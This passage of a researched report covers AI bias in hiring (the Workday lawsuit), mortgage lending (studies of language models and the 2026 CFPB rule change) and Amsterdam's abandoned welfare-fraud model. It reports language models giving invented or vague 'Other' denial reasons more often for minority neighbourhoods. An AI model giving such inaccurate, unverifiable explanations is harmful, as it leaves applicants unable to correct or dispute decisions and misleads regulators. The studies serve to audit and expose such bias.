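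The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding, so this one limits what the EEOC will enforce and supports its proposal to rescind the guidelines. It does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC but can sue even if the agency declines to act. The opinion sets aside age-discrimination law and does not address disability law. Still, Workday and other defendants can ask judges to adopt its reasoning. The statute's wording favours applicants, but the office relies on recent Supreme Court decisions, including a 2026 voting-rights case that limits liability to circumstances strongly suggesting intent. Race and sex claims under Title VII are therefore less secure than before.

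### The June ruling and California law

Thirteen days later, Lin gave the plaintiffs a second legal basis, independent of Title VII. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, of the law firm Duane Morris, explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. If so, the state's law can protect applicants who live elsewhere, and Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable.

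Lin also let Jill Hughes, one of three named plaintiffs who had joined Mobley, pursue a disability claim. The claim concerns asthma and cancer survivorship, according to HR Dive. Hughes alleges that the software can use proxies for illness, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

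Workday denies wrongdoing and said in a statement quoted by Sellers, "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits." Even if true, this mainly answers a claim of disparate treatment, but Mobley's remaining claims concern disparate impact.

### A case about age without age data

The plaintiffs have struggled to obtain the evidence they need. In 2025 Lin expected that Workday could supply applicants' data, because its contracts with employers allow disclosure under a court order. But on May 29, 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that this clause did not give Workday legal control of the data, and refused to make Workday produce it. Under the contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman and colleagues in *California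 Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Beeler also ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret. Attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and the tests were done for legal advice. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not waive the privilege. The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports to the government on its workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the tools in its own hiring.

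*Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, published by Workday, summarises an analysis of Spotlight's grades completed in March 2026. The analysis covers six months of grades measured against Workday's own job requirements, so it is a poor substitute for data from the hundreds of employers and six years at issue.

The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame for the delay. In January 2026, two days before a major deadline, Lin criticised them in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). They had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had sent no subpoenas, and they appeared to have gone months without downloading whole sets of documents.

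Workday's defence now centres on gaps in the evidence. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class, unlike the age collective, can include people who never signed up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective.

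Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to inferring discrimination from rejections alone, but showing that the features are harmless would require comparing the scores of older and younger applicants.

Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few could afford the statistical analysis needed for a claim over one lost job.

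### A second route through credit-reporting law

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, job applicants are making a claim that requires no proof of discrimination. They argue that Eightfold, which makes the Match Score hiring model, is a consumer reporting agency, a legal category that includes credit bureaus and many background-check companies. If they are right, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to the reports Eightfold gives employers. An employer would need an applicant's written permission to obtain a report and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant could then dispute mistakes.

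These rights would help the software engineer whose SQL experience a model overlooked, because the engineer could find the error and have it corrected. Eightfold says its model does not replace human decision-making, but that defence is weaker here than in a discrimination case, because the Act's protections apply even when a report is only part of the reason for a rejection.

The harder question is whether a match score is a consumer report. The applicants' argument is strongest if Eightfold adds information from outside the application, as a background-check company does, and weaker if it only processes what applicants send to each employer. Even a win would not make a biased score illegal, as long as the underlying information was accurate and the employer followed the procedure. But it would give applicants some of the evidence that Mobley has struggled to obtain.

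### How well lawsuits protect applicants

The case against Workday has established, in at least one court, that applicants can sue the vendor directly, which could be a powerful deterrent. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a case that changes one of its tools could affect far more applicants than a case against a single employer. But nobody has shown that the lawsuit has made any hiring tool fairer, and companies can reduce their legal risk in ways that do nothing for applicants. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. That may encourage more testing, but it keeps the results from people who could use them to prove discrimination.

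Lawsuits are also slow. The March 2027 hearing will come four years after Mobley sued and will address only whether applicants can proceed as groups. Some members of the collective applied for jobs in 2020. An order to change the software could still help future applicants, but by then Workday may have replaced the models that assessed the earlier applicants.

Applicants with the least information are the least likely to benefit from the case. To join the age collective, they had to hear about the case, suspect that AI had assessed them and sign up by the deadline. Mobley's amended complaint survived partly because he could cite more than 100 rejections and give details of some. Someone who applied for five jobs and heard nothing back would have had little to show a judge, even if the same software had treated them unfairly.

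## Language models in mortgage lending

American lenders, unlike employers, must tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Mortgage lenders also report their decisions to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, using standard codes for the reasons. Researchers can use these public records to give language models real applications and compare the models' explanations with the lenders'.

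### One application in two neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) used 8,373 home loan applications that lenders had denied, taken from the 2023 records of five states. Each came from a census tract, a small neighbourhood unit, whose population was at least 50% Black, 50% Hispanic or 30% Asian. The researchers wrote a second version of each application, set in a mostly White tract with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. This matched-pair audit varied the neighbourhood rather than the applicant's name, and kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same.

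Neither version stated the applicant's race. The main cue to race was a line giving the tract's minority population as a percentage. Four small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, judged both versions under four prompts, for a total of 8,373 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 267,936 evaluations.

The researchers compared denial rates in 15 combinations of state and group. With no instruction about bias, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in all 15, by an average of 12.0 percentage points. The average gap was 8.8 points for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model adapted for finance, 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.6 points for Mistral-7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications but 34.0% of the same applications when they came from a White tract.

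These gaps probably overstate what would happen across all of a lender's applicants. The prompts contained no credit scores or savings, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information. Lenders had rejected every application in the sample, and a small cue is more likely to matter for a weak application than for a strong one. The percentage is also a much more direct cue than an address, and a lender has no obvious reason to put it in a prompt.

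### Reasons that an applicant cannot check

Mistral-7B would pass most audits of approval rates, but its explanations for denials differed sharply between neighbourhoods. In New York, it denied 20.9% of the applications from Hispanic tracts and 20.9% of the White-tract versions of the same applications. When it denied both versions of an application, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the White-tract ones.

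Someone turned down for having too much debt can pay some of it off, or show that the lender got their income wrong. If the stated reason is "Other", the applicant has nothing to fix or dispute, and a regulator cannot check the reason against the file. Under Regulation B, a reference to the lender's internal standards is not a sufficient reason for a denial, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking this rule. They cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis of data from 2018 to 2021, which found that lenders were already more likely to give "Other" as the reason to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants.

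A specific but invented reason for a denial can be worse than a vague one. Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave credit history as a reason in 57.9% of its denials for Hispanic tracts in Illinois, compared with 49.6% for the White-tract versions, although the prompt contained no information about credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for the minority-tract version in 13 of the 15 combinations, even though the loan was the same share of the property's value in both. If a lender copied such a reason into a denial letter, the applicant might spend months repairing a credit record that was never checked.

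The models could be defended if they had learned how lenders really think, so Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap between each model's reason codes and the lender's. They divided the number of codes the two shared by the number that either had used. If the lender cited one reason and the model cited that reason plus two others, the overlap is 1/3. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. In three of the models, the overlap was usually slightly lower for the minority-tract version, so most of the extra reasons were not ones the lender had given.

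### Why the anti-bias prompts did not reliably help

The researchers tried three instructions. The first told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. The second told it to use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood. The third told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and said that any influence of neighbourhood demographics was illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

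| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood worked best overall, but it still left Llama-3.1-8B with a gap of 5.6 points and slightly widened Qwen's. It also led Llama-3.1-8B to cite credit history against minority-tract applicants more often, which it had not done without the instruction.

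The legal instruction made Qwen's reasons vaguer. In the Illinois comparison for Black tracts, "Other" appeared in 68.1% of the Black-tract denials and 41.7% of the White-tract ones, while nearly every specific reason became less common for the Black-tract version. "Other" was significantly more common for the minority-tract version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group without an instruction, 35 with the legal instruction and 29 with the examiner role. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced the number to 15, so anti-bias wording does not always make this problem worse.

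Agarwal and colleagues suggest that an instruction may draw a model's attention to demographics without stopping it from using them. The prompt format may also partly explain the poor results. The researchers sent every prompt in a generic chat format, which differed from the one the developers had used in training for at least three of the models. The anti-bias text was in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a request, and an unfamiliar format can change how strongly that message affects a model's output.

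### An earlier experiment in which a prompt worked

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better result from an even simpler instruction. The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six copies of each, one for every combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

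The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants, and it gave Black applicants interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Both gaps were larger at low credit scores. Bowen and colleagues estimate that a Black borrower with a score of 654 and an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a White borrower with the same finances. All eight models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

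Adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its interest-rate gap by about 60%, to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model, and it received a credit score, which gave it a better basis for its decision than the small models had. The instruction appeared right beside the question. Race was also an explicit label, which a model can easily identify as what to ignore, while a neighbourhood's minority share looks like another fact about the property.

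Bowen and colleagues also tested subtler cues, but without the instruction. When a name replaced the racial label, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points. When the only cue was a city with a large or small Black population, they found no significant approval gap, though interest rates differed by 0.06 points. Tripathy and Buckmann, whose mortgage applications also differed only in names, found equal approval rates in a newer model. A name or an address alone therefore seems to have a small effect on approvals, and nobody has shown whether an instruction removes it. Bowen and colleagues also didn't ask for reasons, so they wouldn't have noticed if their successful prompt had made explanations vaguer.

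### What lenders use

Neither experiment tested a system that a lender is known to use. Bowen and colleagues say they do not expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with off-the-shelf language models. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, an early report on their experiment, says that lenders were not then relying on AI for key decisions about new loans.

Lenders rely on older automated underwriting systems, which assess applications without seeing the applicant's race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that these systems approve minority applicants less often, and that observable risk factors such as credit scores and debt explain most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. These findings are evidence against widespread disparate treatment, but they don't rule out disparate impact.

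However, lenders are increasingly using AI in work surrounding the lending decision. Agarwal and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. The survey does not separate language models from other AI. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, but according to Agarwal and colleagues these rules focus on outcomes. They might not reveal that a model drafts worse explanations for some neighbourhoods when a conventional system makes the decisions.

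### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can use matched-pair audits and outcome audits to test whether they lend fairly. Mortgage lenders collect data on race for outcome audits but are not allowed to use it to make decisions. For most other loans, lenders have to estimate applicants' race from details such as names and addresses.

If a lender finds a disparity, it can look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. The old official commentary on Regulation B encouraged this. Under it, a practice with a disparate impact could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by "means that are less disparate in their impact".

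Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups. In group A, 740 paid on time and 260 fell behind, compared with 660 and 340 in group B. Model 1 uses the average default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood. Model 2 replaces that with the applicant's own record of paying rent. The lender sets each model to approve 1,340 people.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
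| Correct predictions, of 2,000 | 1,580 (79.0%) | 1,570 (78.5%) |
| Group A approved | 760 (76%) | 710 (71%) |
| Group B approved | 580 (58%) | 630 (63%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Approved borrowers who fell behind | 180 | 185 |
| Reliable payers approved, group A | 670 of 740 (91%) | 628 of 740 (85%) |
| Reliable payers approved, group B | 490 of 660 (74%) | 527 of 660 (80%) |

Model 2 cuts the approval gap from 18 points to 8, but five more borrowers fall behind. A lender that considered only accuracy would choose Model 1 and might never learn that Model 2 existed. Because the number of loans is fixed, choosing Model 2 means that 42 reliable payers in group A lose approval while 37 in group B gain it. The law did not specify how much accuracy a lender had to give up, so a lender could argue that five more late payers meant Model 2 did not work "as well".

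With a conventional model, a lender can drop or replace a variable and fit the model again. With a language model, the lender has to try different models, prompts and application fields. It should compare the reasons the models give as well as their approvals. In Agarwal and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B was by far the least discriminatory of the four models by approvals alone, but it had the widest gaps in the use of "Other" as a reason.

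### The federal credit rule of April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The change took effect on July 21. A lender that uses neutral criteria now breaks the rule only if it designs or applies them as proxies to intentionally favour or harm a group. A lender that doesn't know how a neighbourhood affects its language model's output has no such intention, and now has less reason to find out.

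In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues that the credit law bans only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law only bars discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The bureau also shares the Office of Legal Counsel's concern that fear of liability encourages decisions based on race, and adds that lenders may avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict.

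Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report cites *Griggs* as a guide to the credit law. Regulators of both parties read the law as covering disparate impact for about 50 years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. Other critics told the bureau that disparate-impact claims matter more as lenders adopt AI, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision.

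The bureau's best argument is the wording of the law, but a 2015 Supreme Court decision weakens it. The court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which contains no language about effects. The bureau answers that the court barely explained this, and that the credit law, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no language about effects anywhere. The bureau could well persuade a court that gives priority to text, but probably not one that gives weight to history and purpose.

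The bureau expects the change to lower compliance costs and perhaps make loans cheaper or faster, according to a summary in the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It says it lacks the data to quantify the savings for lenders. It also acknowledges that some consumers may have less legal protection or find it harder to get credit.

**Special-purpose credit programmes.** The credit law lets lenders create programmes for people their usual standards would exclude, and these programmes could previously limit eligibility by race or sex. They address a problem that a better model may not solve. If past discrimination left a group with less wealth, a model that treats applicants with the same finances equally will still approve fewer people from that group.

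For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that for-profit programmes based on other protected traits, such as age, now need evidence that the trait would otherwise have kept each participant from getting the loan. The old standard also covered people who would probably have been refused or offered worse terms. The National Consumer Law Center expects the new requirements to end for-profit programmes in practice, but the requirements for nonprofit programmes have not changed. The CFPB has also withdrawn a 2020 advisory on how lenders could set up special purpose credit programmes, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports.

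### What survives, and the challenges in court

Mortgage applicants have lost less legal protection than other borrowers because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing these claims rests on the statute, which the department cannot change. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, disparate-impact claims now depend mainly on state law. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. Lenders everywhere must still give specific reasons for a denial, so a lender that passes on a model's "Other" as the reason takes a legal risk.

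Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and another nonprofit filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, along with BLDS and SolasAI, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes as providers of statistical analysis and software. The plaintiffs argue that the bureau misread the law and exceeded its authority. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may side with the bureau.

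The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the suit challenges the same three changes: the end of disparate impact, the limits on special-purpose programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. That ban now covers only statements, so a lender's choice of where to advertise or open branches no longer violates it. A test of a lender's decisions would miss people who never applied, as the hiring audits in New York do.

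### State enforcement: the Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement, according to the state attorney general's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest used algorithmic models to decide who got a loan and on what terms. Nothing in the announcement suggests that these were language models, but the alleged failures could also occur with language models.

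The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which made it more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Like the neighbourhood default rate in the example above, this variable is based on other people's debts rather than the applicant's. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The company also allegedly sent inaccurate denial notices, which kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness.

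Earnest agreed to stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the attorney general. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that the agreement took the place of a court order, so no judge ruled on the allegations. But the state can require changes without each borrower first having to prove what the model did, which avoids a problem that delayed the applicants suing Workday.

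The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover ordinary student loans, so disparate-impact claims in a similar case today would rely mainly on state law, and protection varies by state. Mississippi, for example, has no credit discrimination statute, so a borrower there who objected to the college variable would probably have to persuade a court to reject the bureau's reading of the federal law.

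## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model predicted which applications for welfare benefits needed investigation. The city tested the model repeatedly, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. Although Smart Check was predictive rather than generative, it is an unusually good test of safeguards because the city applied most of the ones that experts recommend and documented the results.

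In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation, available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis and reports that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, though the differences did not change the findings.

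### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

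Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, to produce a risk score, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to the score. The model was also designed to detect honest mistakes, so a flag did not necessarily mean suspected fraud.

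*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes how three employees handled each application the model flagged. One enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third employee, from the income department, made the decision. The model could not reject applicants, but its flags could lead to undeserved investigations.

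The city wanted to open fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since recipients must repay any benefits they were not entitled to.

### Excluded variables and the first bias test

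The designers left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age, along with obvious proxies such as postal codes. An older Amsterdam system, the Fraud Scorecard, had counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors.

Leaving out these details could not correct the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. City staff used their judgement to label cases "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that they applied the label subjectively. Any bias in their judgement could still reach the model through proxies, perhaps including the number of addresses.

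To test for this, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's main measure was the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Officials chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It is also practical, because staff need to establish whether the model was right only for the people it flagged.

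Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depends on this choice:

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, the risk of being wrongly flagged was about 30% higher for people without Dutch nationality, but among people whose applications needed no investigation, it was 70% higher. The results differ because staff had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. This left fewer non-Dutch applicants whom the model could wrongly flag. If prejudice had inflated the 60%, the city's measure would understate the harm. In the last row, the disparity is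 reversed. Such a conflict between measures is unavoidable when groups differ in the share labelled investigation-worthy.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which few organisations do before automating a task. The caseworkers made errors more often with women and Dutch nationals.

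### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to remove the nationality bias by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Suppose the data contains 600 people with a Western nationality, half of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 400 people with a non-Western nationality, 70% of them labelled investigation-worthy. The figure for everyone is 58%. In a common version of the method, a case's weight is the overall share of its label divided by that label's share in the person's own group:

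| Label | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 0.58 ÷ 0.50 = 1.16 | 0.58 ÷ 0.70 = 0.83 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84 | 0.42 ÷ 0.30 = 1.40 |

With these weights, 58% of each group counts as investigation-worthy, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model. The numbers are invented, but Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same four kinds of case. The method requires data on people's nationality during training, but not when the model scores a new application.

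In tests, reweighting almost eliminated the nationality gap. The city did not try to correct any other gap. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal averages could hide bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Checking every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical, because each added one leaves fewer people in each group.

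### Approval from reviewers, refusal from recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff not to trust the model's output too readily. These steps could not show how the model would perform on new applicants.

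The people Smart Check would screen opposed it. In late 2021 the team presented it to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives. In response to members' objections, the team used fewer inputs and removed age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the project.

According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to bias in the inputs, the amount of personal data used, and the lack of transparency and democratic control. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. That figure excludes the honest mistakes that the model was also meant to find, but even caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The council gave its advice two months before the city ran the first bias test.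 Most of its objections did not depend on the result, because even a model that spread its mistakes evenly would have used personal data to cast suspicion on people who had asked for help.

Recipients had good reason for distrust. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) argues that a discriminatory algorithm contributed to the scandal and that such systems are practically impossible to build without bias.

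Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. This doesn't answer the argument about proportionality. Officials had a better reply. They said caseworkers already screened every application, made biased mistakes and caused many needless investigations. Applicants would still face that screening if the city rejected the model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory but didn't accept that an algorithm was the remedy. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, which assists recipients, feared that officials would hide behind the software and that its mistakes would be harder to correct.

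### What happened in the live pilot

Internal tests had suggested that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. According to the city, the pilot ran from April to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now affected the applicants.

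The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, much as before | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | Not checked | Parents | Parents, by more than before | Parents |

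The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Open Research Amsterdam, however, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more convincing because it rests on results for each group, which Lighthouse Reports published. The pilot's design made the disagreement possible, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the main phase and nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

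The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, which made its scores too high. If the true share was 50% in training and 7% in the pilot, and the model was otherwise accurate, a score of 0.56 would correspond to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1, in training. Multiplying by 7 ÷ 93 to adjust for the lower share in the pilot gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of 9%. The city would then have been investigating people with a 9% chance of a problem as if the chance were 56%, which a higher threshold would have fixed.

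### How the bias could change direction

The change of direction is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause. The correction may not have suited the new applicants. Nationality was not an input to the model, so reweighting could only change the effect of other inputs. For example, it might have reduced the effect of having several addresses and increased the effect of past benefits. If the people who applied in the summer of 2023 differed from earlier applicants on these inputs, a correction that had balanced the old data could overcorrect.

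The labels may also have contributed to the apparent bias. Staff decided whether each flag was justified, and they worked under different conditions in the pilot, when their findings affected real applicants. The pilot's errors, like the caseworkers' errors, fell on women and Dutch nationals. If staff cleared these applicants more often, both processes would appear biased against them.

Chance could also account for some of the change. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be about 22%. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women instead, the same percentage gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At the lower error rate, the city would need about 6,400 applications to detect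 such a gap reliably, four times as many as in the pilot.

A city that wants to test fairness in a pilot should therefore work out beforehand how many applicants it needs and how large a gap would end the project. It should also have caseworkers screen a random share of the same applications, and investigate a few that neither they nor the model flagged to learn which problems both missed. Amsterdam's pilot was worth running despite its flaws, because earlier tests had suggested that the nationality bias was gone.

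### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve and test the model, a reasonable request given the small numbers, but they could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend a biased algorithm. The city council accepted his decision in April 2024.

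The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city's register entry now lists the model as out of use, but still includes the pre-pilot claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Stopping the model also meant keeping a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model applies the same error to every applicant, while caseworkers' errors vary. That justifies caution about the model, but it doesn't justify neglecting bias among caseworkers. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

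In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced one useful step, a pilot that would add random checks to the investigations that staff start because something looks suspicious. Random checks show how common problems are in each group without relying on anyone's suspicions. They could reveal bias among caseworkers and would also have given Smart Check better training data.

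### Being consulted, shaping the design or being able to refuse

The city presents Smart Check as an example of successful participation. Open Research Amsterdam describes the Participation Council's role as crucial and notes that the final decision reflected its concerns. The council did shape the design, which is more than many consultations achieve, but it could not veto the system. The city stopped Smart Check because of the pilot's results, 20 months after the council had told it to stop.

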